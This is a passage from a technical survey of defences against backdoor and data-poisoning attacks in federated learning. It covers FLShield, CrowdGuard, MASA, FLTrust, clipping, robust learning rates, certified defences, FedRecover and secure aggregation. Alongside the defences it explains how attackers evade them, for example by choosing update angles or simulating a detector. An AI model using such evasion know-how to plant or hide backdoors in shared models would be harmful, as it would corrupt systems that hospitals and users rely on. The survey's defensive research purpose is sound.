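Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), in *FLShield*, argue that a server often cannot obtain clean data, and that any dataset it did collect might not represent its varied clients. *FLShield* has clients validate the updates instead, but a malicious validator could then try to reconstruct another client's training data from that client's model, or lie about the results.

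FLShield tests blends of several clients' updates, because testing only the combined model would protect privacy but attackers could then make every round fail. The server either groups similar updates or takes each update in turn and mixes in others that point in a similar direction. Validators report how much each blend lowers the loss on each class, compared with the previous shared model. Reporting by class makes honest reports more alike when validators hold different mixtures of classes. The server discards outlying reports, averages the rest and ranks the blends by their worst class, since a targeted attack may harm only one class. It keeps the top half of the blends, then clips and averages the updates they represent.

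FLShield keeps half, so it assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. It thus loses the main advantage that Cao and colleagues claimed for reference data. Kabir and colleagues also tested validators that knew the defence and falsified their reports. These validators had little success overall, but one attack reduced the grouping version's detection rates by 10% when the clients were planting a divided trigger.

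*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) lets clients examine one another's individual models, but only inside secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that the rest of the computer cannot read. The clients vote on which models look poisoned, and the server clusters the votes to limit the effect of false ones. Checking 20 models took a client 29.5 seconds on average. CrowdGuard also needs an honest majority and suitable hardware on both the clients and the server, so it is more practical for hospitals than for phones.

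### Finding a backdoor without its trigger

Clean data are most useful against attacks that visibly worsen a model's performance on clean data, which backdoors are designed to avoid. For example, a backdoor can target green cars, which are so rare in CIFAR-10 that a random sample of 100 images has only about a 5% chance of containing one, and a sample of 500 about a 22% chance. If the sample contains no green cars, Zeno gives a backdoored update the same score as an honest update that has the same length and lowers the loss on the sample by the same amount.

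FLTrust has a related gap, because the server can learn from its root dataset which direction improves the main task, but not which other directions are harmless. An update at right angles to the server's gets no weight. An update at an angle of θ gets a trust score of cos θ, and after rescaling, its sideways part is sin θ times the length of the server's update. The trust score multiplies this sideways part, and the product cos θ sin θ is greatest at 45 degrees, where it equals one half. If honest clients supply most of the total trust, a backdoor attacker can therefore do best by sending an update that moves equally far in the server's direction and sideways. Rescaling limits how far one client can push the model sideways, but many clients can add their pushes together.

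Kabir and colleagues compared the defences against DBA, the divided-trigger attack, with 40% of clients malicious. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 66.3% of the time with plain averaging, 20.2% with FLTrust and 1.7% with either version of FLShield. When attackers instead relabelled one class as another, they succeeded 42.1% of the time with averaging and 35.3% with FLTrust, but no more than 6.1% with FLShield. FLTrust's 2% in the earlier table was measured against a backdoor planted with enlarged updates, and does not hold for every targeted attack.

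Some methods look for side effects of a backdoor on clean inputs. Rieger and colleagues argue that an attacker can leave the model's final answers on clean images unchanged but must alter some neurons in its deeper layers to make it respond to the trigger. They also argue that attackers cannot hide these changes in all layers without weakening the backdoor. CrowdGuard's validators therefore compare the outputs of hidden layers and repeatedly remove models that differ significantly from the others. In varied experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method caught every poisoned model and accepted every honest one.

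MASA, the method in *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2024), identifies backdoored models by how quickly they forget the main task. The server trains each client's model in reverse on a small clean dataset, which raises its loss on that task. The parameters behind a backdoor do little on clean inputs, so Xu and colleagues expected the reverse training to act mainly on the other parameters and make a backdoored model forget faster. In a trial with six clients, the two malicious models did have much higher losses.

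When clients hold different classes, honest models also forget at different rates. To reduce this problem, MASA first blends each update with the average of all updates, in a 70:30 ratio in the main setting. The server then runs five passes of reverse training, adds up each model's losses and excludes any model whose total is at least one standard deviation above the median.

MASA reduced the average success rate of three backdoor attacks from almost 100% to 0.9% in tests with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images on the server. Accuracy without an attack was 91.2%, compared with 91.4% for averaging. But MASA is sensitive to the cut-off it uses to reject updates. When the images were divided unevenly among clients, it kept 98.5% of honest updates and let through 6.8% of malicious ones. With the cut-off at 1.5 standard deviations, it let through 71.7% of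 malicious updates.

Xu and colleagues assume that attackers do not know which defence the server uses. This seriously limits the defence, because an informed attacker could simulate the reverse training and adjust its model until the model forgets at a normal rate. They also assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, since the method looks for outliers. Clean data make the detector more sensitive, but it still needs an honest majority.

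### When the reference data are wrong

In most of these experiments, the reference data came from the same dataset as the clients' data. Cao and colleagues tested what happens otherwise by filling more and more of the root dataset with examples of one class. These are FLTrust's error rates on CIFAR-10, where 10% is the representative share:

| Share of root data from one class | No attack | Adaptive attack |
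|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 20% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

An error rate of 90% is no better than guessing among ten classes. At 60%, the model still seemed fine without an attack, so an operator could overlook the problem until one came. The test changed only the balance of classes, but a hospital's reference scans could contain every diagnosis in the right proportion and still come from a single type of scanner.

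Public data may differ from the clients' data in many ways at once. The survey and benchmark *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) used SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, as the reference data for recognising handwritten digits. Under three attacks, Sageflow lost 0.4 to 9.5 points of accuracy on MNIST and 1.3 to 21.1 on USPS, both sets of handwritten digits. The benchmark did not run Sageflow with matching reference data, so the mismatch may not have caused the larger losses.

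Poisoned reference data are more dangerous. If the root dataset contained images with the trigger and the false label, the server update would point partly towards the backdoor, and clients planting it would gain trust. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail in this case, whether the poison comes from the internet or from an insider. They reply that it is practical for a provider to make 100 examples itself. That is convincing for handwritten digits, but less so for rare diseases, where each label may require a specialist and a patient's consent.

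### Should the server have such data at all?

Clean data held by the server need not violate privacy or make federated learning unnecessary if the dataset is small and comes from people who agreed to provide it. Kabir and colleagues say that such data conflict with the fundamentals of federated learning, and they could have either problem in mind. FLTrust's 100 root examples were enough to judge the clients' updates, but a model trained only on those examples had an error rate of 21% on unevenly divided MNIST, compared with 5% when the clients took part.

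This argument for using reference data holds only if the server has a small amount of it. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) use clean data to repair the combined model. They say the server's share must stay at around 1% to 4% of the training data. With much more, the server could train a good model alone. The largest share they use is 2,000 examples, fewer than the average client's 2,400.

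Fenaux and colleagues suggest three sources of reference data: public data, data that some users volunteer, and a trusted client that acts as the server and uses its own data. Each source has its own problems. Public data may not match the task, and strangers may have tampered with them. Volunteers may differ from other users, and an attacker can volunteer too, so someone has to check what they send. Cao and colleagues report that Google has its employees type on Gboard to create a root dataset. This makes tampering harder, but the data may not capture how teenagers or speakers of minority languages write.

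In a group of hospitals or banks, a trusted client is the most natural source of reference data because the members know one another. But that client's data then become the standard for everyone else's. With FLTrust, a children's hospital could lose influence because its updates point away from those of the general hospital that supplies the reference. Among competing banks, the one that supplies the reference would have an incentive to favour updates that suit its own customers.

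## Limiting each client's influence and repairing the model

A server that cannot tell malicious clients from honest ones can still limit how far each client moves the model, and repair the model if an attack succeeds. Limiting clients requires neither a detector nor clean data, but it works only if few clients are malicious.

### Clipping updates and adding noise

In norm clipping, the server sets a limit C on the length of an update and replaces each update Δₖ with

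Δₖ / max(1, ‖Δₖ‖ / C)

The server leaves an update shorter than C unchanged and scales a longer one down to length C, keeping its direction. It could instead discard longer updates, but Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the limit will stay within it either way.

If the server clips each update to a maximum length of C and takes the plain average, f malicious clients among the K in a round contribute at most fC/K to that average. With C = 1, K = 100 and f = 1, this is 0.01 per round. Over 300 rounds it can add up to 3, or three times the maximum length of a single update, but only if the attacker pushes in the same direction every round and honest training undoes none of it. If honest training undid 5% of the accumulated backdoor each round, the total would level off at 0.2.

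The bound assumes that every client has the same weight. *BackFed* weights clients equally so that they cannot gain influence by exaggerating how much data they hold.

Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, each a client with about 100 images. Thirty clients took part in each round, one of them always malicious, and the attacker tried to make the model classify certain people's sevens as ones. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to the model then helped.

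The usable range was therefore narrow, and Sun and colleagues do not explain how to find it. The right limit also varies between tasks. In *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020) found that honest updates had a length of about 6 in one task and 1.5 to 2 in another. FLAME avoids a fixed limit by clipping updates to the median length. If secure aggregation hides the updates, the server cannot measure them, so clients have to prove that they have kept to the limit.

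Noise is a weak defence against an attacker who pushes the model in the same direction every round. Suppose the server adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a parameter in each round. After 300 rounds the noise typically adds up to about 0.17, because most of it cancels out, while a push of 0.01 per round adds up to 3. Later attacks such as A3FL also worked well against clipping.

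### The link with differential privacy

Sun and colleagues took clipping and noise from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the result of a computation reveals little about any one participant. When the guarantee covers whole clients, adding or removing one client changes the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. A small ε means strong privacy. A small ε also protects against poisoning, since a client that can barely affect the outcome cannot make a backdoored model much more likely.

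This protection weakens quickly when attackers collude, because f clients can multiply the probability of a backdoored model by up to e^(fε). With ε = 1, that limit is 2.7 for one client but about 22,000 for ten, which is too high to protect the model.

Sun and colleagues call their version "weak" differential privacy because the noise is much smaller than privacy requires. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated their approach on other data and confirmed that it gives participants no reasonable privacy. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, clipping reduced the backdoor's success to about 43%, and adding noise reduced it to about 35%. In another test, the weak version reduced the backdoor's success to 14%. Full differential privacy with ε = 2.5, applied by the clients themselves, reduced it to 10%, but main-task accuracy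 dropped to 67%.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found the same trade-off. Their backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 clients in a round, and the settings that stopped it also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. If the noise is mild enough to keep the model useful, the formal guarantee is too weak to matter, so the operator is relying on test results.

### Reversing parameters on which clients disagree

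Clipping limits the length of an update but not its direction. Ozdayi and colleagues proposed the robust learning rate, which also uses the direction, one parameter at a time. Each client's update counts as a vote for the parameter to rise or fall. If one side leads by at least a threshold of θ votes, the server applies the average update for that parameter as usual. Otherwise, it reverses the sign of the average before applying it.

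With ten clients and a threshold of 4, a parameter moves normally if eight updates raise it and two lower it, because the difference is 6. If six raise it and four lower it, the difference is 2, so the defence reverses the update and an average of +0.03 becomes −0.03. Ozdayi and colleagues conjecture that a backdoor needs some parameters to move in a direction that honest clients do not support. Reversing the updates to those parameters moves the model away from the backdoor, whereas freezing the parameters would only stop the backdoor from getting stronger.

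They tested the rule on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, which they divided evenly and at random among the clients. A tenth of the clients were malicious and trained the model to classify sandals marked with a plus sign as sneakers.

| Server's method | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | 1% | 93.5% |
| Averaging | 100% | 93.4% |
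| Averaging with clipping and noise | 100% | 93.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 100% | 92.8% |
| FoolsGold | 100% | 93.1% |
| Averaging with robust learning rate | 0% | 92.9% |

Clipping and noise worked in Sun and colleagues' test but had no effect in this one. In the earlier test, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted sevens, which helped to undo the attack. In this one, no honest client had sandals with a plus sign, so the attackers could plant the backdoor with updates of ordinary length.

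On CIFAR-10, the robust learning rate reduced attack success from 88.6% to 9.0% and accuracy from 79.4% to 77.5%. It also slows training, but Ozdayi and colleagues found that the server can train normally at first and switch the rule on near the end, which takes less time and still removes a backdoor already in the model.

The rule works best when honest clients agree. The proof that training converges requires each parameter to miss the threshold less than a quarter of the time, which is a demanding condition when clients' data differ. Suppose two of the ten clients are hospitals treating a rare disease and need a parameter to rise, while the other eight have no use for it and split evenly. The vote is six to four, which misses the threshold. If the two hospitals' updates make the average positive, the server lowers the parameter, which is worse for them than having their updates ignored.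 Attackers could also exploit close votes to reverse useful updates and reduce the model's accuracy.

### Certificates and what they cover

When a backdoor fails in an experiment, the result applies only to that attack with those settings, and a better attack may succeed. A certificate is a proof that no attack in a defined class can change the model's output for a given input. The bound fC/K is also proven, but it limits the change in the model's parameters, and even a small change in them might change a prediction.

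*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies predictions by adding noise to the model. In each round, the server combines the updates, scales down the whole model if its parameter vector exceeds a length limit, and adds random noise. After training, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model, and the copies vote on each input. If the vote is clear, a small change to the model's parameters before the noise is added cannot change the winner.

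The allowed movement depends on the margin. Let p_A be the winner's share of the vote and p_B the runner-up's. The winner stays the same as long as the distributions of noisy models with and without the attack have a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different they are, of at most

−log(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²)

If the winner has 70% of the vote and the runner-up 10%, this is about 0.32. For noise with standard deviation σ, the certificate then holds if the attack has moved the model's parameters by a total of less than about 0.79σ. Xie and colleagues use σ = 0.01 for the final vote, so the limit is about 0.008.

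A second theorem bounds how far a backdoor can move the model, and the two theorems together give the largest trigger for which the prediction is safe. That trigger is smaller when there are more attackers, or when they poison more of their data or enlarge their updates more. The proof requires a convex loss, so the experiments used logistic regression instead of a neural network. It also assumes that the attackers all carry out model replacement in the same round and train honestly in every other round.

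In their experiments, Xie and colleagues calculated the certificates with a constant that only covers attackers who change training images but not their labels, although most backdoors rely on false labels. They say the method can be extended to cover changes to labels.

More noise gives stronger certificates but a less accurate model. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against a newer attack, F3BA, on tasks outside the theorem's conditions. Adding enough noise to stop the attack in most rounds reduced the model's main-task accuracy by nearly half.

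Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *FLCert* that one malicious client can defeat CRFL's guarantee by using a different attack. Their own guarantee covers anything malicious clients might do. The server divides the clients into separate groups, trains one model per group, and has the models vote on each input. It assigns clients to groups by a fixed function of their user IDs, so a malicious client can corrupt only one model and cannot choose which.

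Each corrupted model can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. If the winner has n_y votes and the runner-up n_z, the prediction therefore survives any attack by up to

m* = ⌊(n_y − n_z − t) / 2⌋

malicious clients, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With 301 votes against 90, the prediction is safe from 105 attackers, who could at most make it 196 against 195. Cao and colleagues prove that no larger number can be guaranteed without assumptions about how the groups train their models.

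On MNIST, with 1,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, and 500 groups, the reported certified accuracy is 81%, meaning that at least 81% of test images receive the correct label whatever the malicious clients do. An experiment with a particular attack would normally show a higher accuracy, because that attack is unlikely to be the worst possible.

The guarantee comes with lower accuracy because each model learns from very little data. In this example, a group has on average two clients with about 120 images in total, only slightly more than the 100 that were too few to train a good model in the FLTrust experiments. Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy. Larger groups would make each model more accurate, but there would be fewer groups, so the vote would tolerate fewer attackers.

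Ten hospitals split into three groups could tolerate one malicious member, though only on inputs where all three models agree. But if 0.1% of 10 million phones are malicious, there are 10,000 attackers, and the server needs more than 20,000 groups to guarantee anything. Each client trains in only one group, so it need not do more work than usual, but every prediction in that case requires running more than 20,000 models.

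Cao and colleagues also describe a version with randomly drawn groups, which extends *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021). With 100 clients there are about 17 trillion possible groups of ten, so the server trains models for only a sample, and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Even a unanimous vote would be safe from at most six attackers, because if there were seven, more than half of all groups would contain at least one.

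Each of these certificates applies to a single input. A certificate for a photograph of a stop sign does not cover the same sign with a trigger on it, so Cao and colleagues measure protection against backdoors on images that contain the trigger. A certificate means only that the attackers did not change the label, which may still be wrong.

### Removing a backdoor with clean data

If the server has some clean data, it can try to repair the model after combining the updates. In fine-tuning, it trains the model a little further on those data in the hope of removing the backdoor. A useful repair must also preserve accuracy, because starting again from random parameters would remove any backdoor, as Fenaux and colleagues note, but would also destroy everything else the model had learned.

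Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data can leave a backdoor in place. A neuron that responds only to the trigger outputs zero on clean images, so training on them hardly changes its parameters. Fenaux and colleagues tried super-fine-tuning, which starts with a high learning rate to move the model further. In federated models, this often made the gradients grow out of control and ruined the parameters, until they clipped the gradients. With 2,000 clean examples, the modified method removed a simple CIFAR-10 backdoor planted by one of 20 clients.

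In pruning, the server measures how strongly each neuron responds to clean inputs and deletes those that respond least, often fine-tuning the model afterwards to recover lost accuracy. This makes sense if backdoors occupy spare capacity in the network, a conjecture that Sun and colleagues take from earlier work on pruning. An attacker who expects pruning can try to build the backdoor from neurons that the main task also needs, so that deleting them would damage the model. If the server has no clean data, clients could measure the neurons' activity instead, but malicious clients could lie about the results.

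Fenaux and colleagues argue that limits and repairs have opposite weaknesses. Detectors and robust aggregation work best when malicious updates are far from honest ones, while fine-tuning works best when they are close, because the backdoor is then weaker and takes less retraining to remove. An attacker who faces only one defence can choose a distance at which it fails. An attacker who faces both needs an update close enough to honest ones to pass the detector or robust aggregation, but far enough away to survive fine-tuning. No such update exists if the ranges of distance at which the two defences work overlap sufficiently. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that the overlap is complete but do not prove it.

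### Replaying the training without the attackers

Once the server knows which clients were malicious, it can retrain the model from scratch without them. This removes their influence but makes the honest clients repeat all their work. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, propose that the server do most of it instead. During the original training, the server stores every shared model and every client's update. After a detector has identified the attackers, the server starts again with a new model and estimates what each remaining client would send:

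ĝ = ḡ + H(ŵ − w̄)

Here ḡ is the gradient the client sent in the same round of the original training, w̄ the shared model at that time, ŵ the model in the new training, and H an estimate of how quickly that client's gradient changes with the parameters. FLDetector makes similar predictions with one H for all clients, but Cao and colleagues found this too inaccurate for recovery.

The errors in these estimates build up, so the clients still have to compute some real updates. By default they do so in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that and in the last five, as well as whenever an estimate contains an unusually large value. In a training run of 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule requires real updates in about 222 rounds, 89% fewer than if clients computed them in every round.

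On MNIST, with 40 of 100 clients planting a backdoor, FedRecover reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 1%. Its error rate was 7%, the same as retraining from scratch, and clients did 88% less work on average. Fine-tuning needed about 1,000 clean examples to match this, and did much worse when those examples came from a different distribution. Cao and colleagues proved that the recovered model stays close to the retrained one if the loss is strongly convex and the estimation errors are bounded, but acknowledge that these assumptions may not hold for neural networks.

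The original FedRecover experiments used four fairly simple datasets. Khan and colleagues retested the method in 2025 and largely confirmed the results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where it came within 1 and 2.5 percentage points of the accuracy without an attack. It fell 11 points short on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, and 19 points short on CIFAR-10. It failed to recover fully on these two datasets even without an attack on the original training, so the shortfall came from its estimates.

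Retraining from scratch also did better for the same amount of communication. When clients computed 20% of their updates, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy, and retraining for the equivalent 40 rounds reached about 80%. Khan and colleagues conclude that with a fast training algorithm, FedRecover may not be needed. The original MNIST experiments took 2,000 rounds because clients trained on one small batch per round. With FedAvg and better settings, Khan and colleagues reached 98% in 50 rounds, fewer than the 222 in which FedRecover would need real updates from clients.

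Cao and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, finding that retraining with 50 batches per round needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times as much computation by the clients. FedRecover could therefore still suit small devices with little computing power. But such devices rarely take part often enough to leave the history FedRecover needs, and Khan and colleagues consider it incompatible with cross-device learning. Hospitals do have the history, but they usually have the resources to retrain.

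FedRecover also depends on the detector that identifies the attackers. Cao and colleagues found that FedRecover tolerated many detection errors on MNIST. In the retest, when the detector missed 30% of the attackers and wrongly removed 30% of the honest clients, accuracy recovered only to 67%, compared with 82% without an attack.

Finally, the server has to store the clients' updates. Khan and colleagues needed about 200 gigabytes for a small MNIST model. With 100 clients, 1,000 rounds and a model of 10 million parameters, the updates would take up about 4 terabytes. Storing them is also a privacy risk. Cao and colleagues concede that someone who breaks into the server after training could obtain information that the server would otherwise have deleted.

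## Relying on cryptographic proof, secure hardware and records

Stored updates are a privacy risk because they can reveal the data used to compute them. In a keyboard model with separate parameters for each word, an update that changes the parameters for a rare drug's name suggests that the user typed it. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) note in *RoFL* that researchers have reconstructed private training data from individual updates.

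Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, which protects honest clients from the server but also hides attackers from Krum, FLTrust and most detectors. The server can regain some control by requiring clients to prove facts about their hidden updates, or by examining the updates inside secure hardware that its own staff cannot inspect. Signed records can help identify an attacker afterwards.

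### How masks hide an update

In the usual method, which Bonawitz and colleagues introduced in 2017, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose clients A, B and C want to add up their values, 5, 3 and 9, and do all arithmetic modulo 100, so that 123 becomes 23 and −24 becomes 76. A and B share the mask 37, A and C share 81, and B and C share 52.

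| Client | Update | Masks | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +37 + 81 | 23 |
| B | 3 | −37 + 52 | 18 |
| C | 9 | −81 − 52 | 76 |

The received values add up to 117, which becomes 17, the sum of the three updates. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. The server learns nothing from a single value, which could stand for any update. If C loses its connection before sending anything, its masks stay in A's and B's values. Clients therefore share backup information in advance that lets the server remove the masks of clients that drop out.

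Suppose that C is malicious and uses an update of 60 instead of 9. It sends 27, which looks as random as 76 did. The total becomes 68, and the server cannot tell which client is responsible. C could also subtract the wrong masks and make the total meaningless, because the original protocol guarantees privacy but not a correct result.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret. For example, a client could prove that its update is within a length limit or that it carried out a training step correctly. According to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), most systems prove only simple statements because complicated ones require too much computation from clients.

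RoFL, a system by Lycklama and colleagues, enforces norm clipping on hidden updates. It can limit either the length of the whole update or the size of each parameter.

1. The client shrinks its update to meet the limit and rounds each parameter to a whole number.
2. It sends a commitment to each parameter, which works like a sealed envelope. The server cannot see the value, and the client cannot change it later.
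3. It proves that every committed value lies in the permitted range. For a limit on length, it also commits to the squares of the parameters and proves that their sum is small enough.
4. The server checks the proofs and combines the commitments, which reveals only the sum of the updates.

The commitment to a parameter w with mask r is the pair (gʷhʳ, gʳ), where g and h are public elements of a group in which nobody can feasibly work out large exponents. Multiplying the clients' commitments adds their exponents, so the first parts combine to g^(Σw) h^(Σr). The server learns Σr from the secure aggregation protocol, divides out h^(Σr) and works out Σw from g^(Σw), which is feasible because Σw is fairly small. It uses the second parts, gʳ, to check that the clients' masks add up to Σr.

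RoFL limits individual parameters as well as length, because a limit on length alone could miss a large parameter. For example, if only the last two digits count, a parameter of 10 has a square of 100, which becomes 0 and adds nothing to the sum of squares.

The server can choose the limit by asking clients for the lengths of their updates and multiplying the median by 1.5. It does not have to verify the answers as long as most clients are honest.

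A client took about 155 seconds to produce the proofs for 262,000 parameters on a fast cloud machine, and about three times as long on a weaker one. For a limit on the update's length, the client uploaded 75 megabytes, 72 times the size of an unprotected update. For a limit on each parameter, it uploaded 51 megabytes, or 48 times the size. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each client.

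RoFL has two shortcuts. The server can check a random sample of parameters, which it chooses after the client has committed to all of them, or clients can compress their updates before committing. Lycklama and colleagues measured the effect with 48 clients and a 273,000-parameter CIFAR-10 model, but extrapolated the two longest times.

| What clients prove | Time per round | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
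| Nothing (secure aggregation only) | 21 s | 86% |
| Limit on every parameter | 2,216 s | 85% |
| Limit on a random sample of parameters | 131 s | 85% |
| Limit on length | 2,250 s | 85% |
| Limit on length, compressed update | 208 s | 82% |

The random sample works well if an attacker has to exceed the limit in many places. If 0.5% of the parameters are too large, a sample of about 3,700 misses all of them only about once in 100 million attempts. But the same sample would catch a single oversized parameter only about 1.4% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues argue that an attack on so few parameters would have to be extremely sophisticated. However, the attack that El Mhamdi and colleagues built against Krum in 2018 exploits large changes to single parameters, which is a reason for more caution.

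Sources disagree about what happens when a proof fails. Lycklama and colleagues write that the server discards the update and flags the client. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021) write in *EIFFeL* that the server has to abandon the round, because recovering the sum requires every client's masks. If they are right, attackers can stop training without poisoning anything. With 1% of clients malicious and 100 clients per round, 63% of rounds would include at least one attacker.

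### Testing hidden updates in other ways

EIFFeL removes invalid updates and continues with the rest. The server can choose almost any test that checks one update at a time. The clients use Shamir's secret sharing to run this test on one another's updates without seeing them.

To share the number 5 so that any two clients can recover it, its owner picks a random line that equals 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 3x. Clients 1, 2 and 3 get the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. One share alone is compatible with every possible secret, but two shares determine the line. Shares can also be added. If someone else shares the number 4 with the line 4 + 2x, the clients get 6, 8 and 10, and their totals of 14, 19 and 24 lie on a line that equals 9 at x = 0. The clients can therefore reveal the sum of the two secrets without revealing either one. To protect a secret from m colluding clients,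 the owner uses a curve that takes m + 1 points to determine.

A training round in EIFFeL has four stages:

1. The clients publish encryption keys, and the server publishes the test.
2. Each client splits its update, and a proof that the update passes the test, into encrypted shares for the other clients.
3. The clients check their shares and publish short summaries of the proofs. The server combines the summaries, uses an error-correcting code to deal with false ones, and excludes clients whose updates fail.
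4. The remaining clients add up their shares of the accepted updates, and the server reconstructs the total.

The proof in stage 2 has to cover every multiplication in the test, but not the additions, which clients can do on their own shares. The owner of the update encodes the inputs of all the multiplications in two polynomials, f and g, and the results in a third, h. If the results are correct, h equals f × g everywhere. If any are wrong, h and f × g agree at only a few points, so checking one random point almost always exposes the error. In the experiments of Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, a false proof would pass about once in a trillion attempts.

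EIFFeL's error correction works only if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious, or at most 32 out of 100. EIFFeL therefore tolerates fewer attackers than the median does.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried four tests: a limit on length, a limit on the distance from a reference update, a variant of Zeno, and similarity to the previous round's combined update. They set the thresholds with 10,000 clean examples, a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and far more than the 1% to 4% that Fenaux and colleagues consider acceptable. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues say a smaller dataset would do. EIFFeL proves that an update passed the test, but someone still has to supply a good test, whatever the size of the dataset.

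With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, and updates of 1,000 numbers, a round took 2.4 seconds. With 250 clients it took 10.4 seconds, because the time grows roughly with the square of the number of clients. At that rate, a round with 5,000 phones would take more than an hour. For CIFAR-10, the clients compressed 273,000 parameters to 10,000 numbers. A round then took 20.5 seconds, each client transferred 132 megabytes, and accuracy fell by about 7%.

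### Fewer messages or more servers

EIFFeL makes every client check every other client. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) gives most of this work to a committee of about 500 clients. Each client encrypts its update with a fresh key and proves that it did so correctly and that the update is within the size limits. The server removes clients whose proofs fail and adds up the other encrypted updates. The committee members, who hold shares of the keys, give the server only the sum of the keys, which decrypts the sum of the updates. A key has 256 numbers however long the update is, so the committee's work does not grow with the model.

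Armadillo needs three exchanges of messages, while ACORN-robust, the best earlier protocol of this kind, needs 9 to 13. Each exchange takes time because the server has to wait for slow phones, and some clients drop out. If 1% drop out each time, about a fifth are gone after 20 exchanges. In simulations with 1,000 clients, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds and ACORN-robust took at least 203 to 341. Ma and colleagues had to estimate how much computation ACORN-robust needs because its inventors never implemented it.

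They tested updates of up to about 16,000 parameters, a seventeenth the size of the CIFAR-10 model above, and say that large language models are out of scope. They also assume that the server follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn the clients' secrets. RoFL also claims privacy against a server that breaks the protocol, but Ma and colleagues object that nobody has formally proved this for the version with proofs about updates.

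None of these systems can run Krum or the median, which compare clients with one another. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) says it is unclear whether such rules are compatible with existing secure aggregation methods, most of which can only compute sums. An earlier system, BREA, ran a version of Krum on hidden updates, but it revealed the distance between every pair of updates and was 18.5 times slower than EIFFeL with 250 clients.

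ELSA uses two servers. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts, such as 42 and −37 for the number 5, and sends one to each server. Together, the servers check that the update is within a length limit. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) explains that honest clients' updates stay private even if one of the servers is malicious.

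*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) uses two or more servers to run Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust on encrypted updates. Sorting and comparing encrypted numbers is slow, so the clients first multiply their updates by a common random factor that the servers do not know. The servers then decrypt and compare the disguised values. If five clients' values are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and −10 and the factor is 7, the servers work with 5.6, 6.3, 7, 8.4 and −70, and the middle value still belongs to the same client. A common factor does not hide the ratios between values, so the servers can learn more from the disguised values than they would from a sum. Clients can verify that the servers applied the rule correctly, provided at least one server is honest. Kasyap and colleagues report that PRoVeFL is up to ten times as fast as ELSA.

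All these guarantees fail if the servers collude. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider independent servers unrealistic for a company such as Meta, which would need someone like Google to do half the computing for a model that only Meta wants. Lycklama and colleagues heard from people in the industry that organisations had struggled to set up such arrangements, even with a non-profit as the second party. A group of hospitals may find it easier, since two of them could each run a server.

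### Letting hardware inspect the updates

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that neither the rest of the machine, including its operating system, nor its administrators can read or alter. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to a graphics processor, as *ExclaveFL* (2024) explains. A server could decrypt the updates only inside this environment, run any detector or robust rule there, and release nothing but the combined model. The defence could then examine individual updates without the operator seeing them.

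Clients need evidence that the server really works this way, which they get through remote attestation. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes the procedure for a system that collects statistics from people's devices:

1. The operator publishes the program for outsiders to examine, along with its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The protected environment produces a signed statement, called a quote, that identifies the program it is running.
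3. The client checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the program is the published one.
4. Only then does the client send its data.

*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) refers to code that Google has published for confidential federated computing. Because the code is public, outsiders can examine the program that an attestation quote identifies, but they cannot tell from the code which Google products use it.

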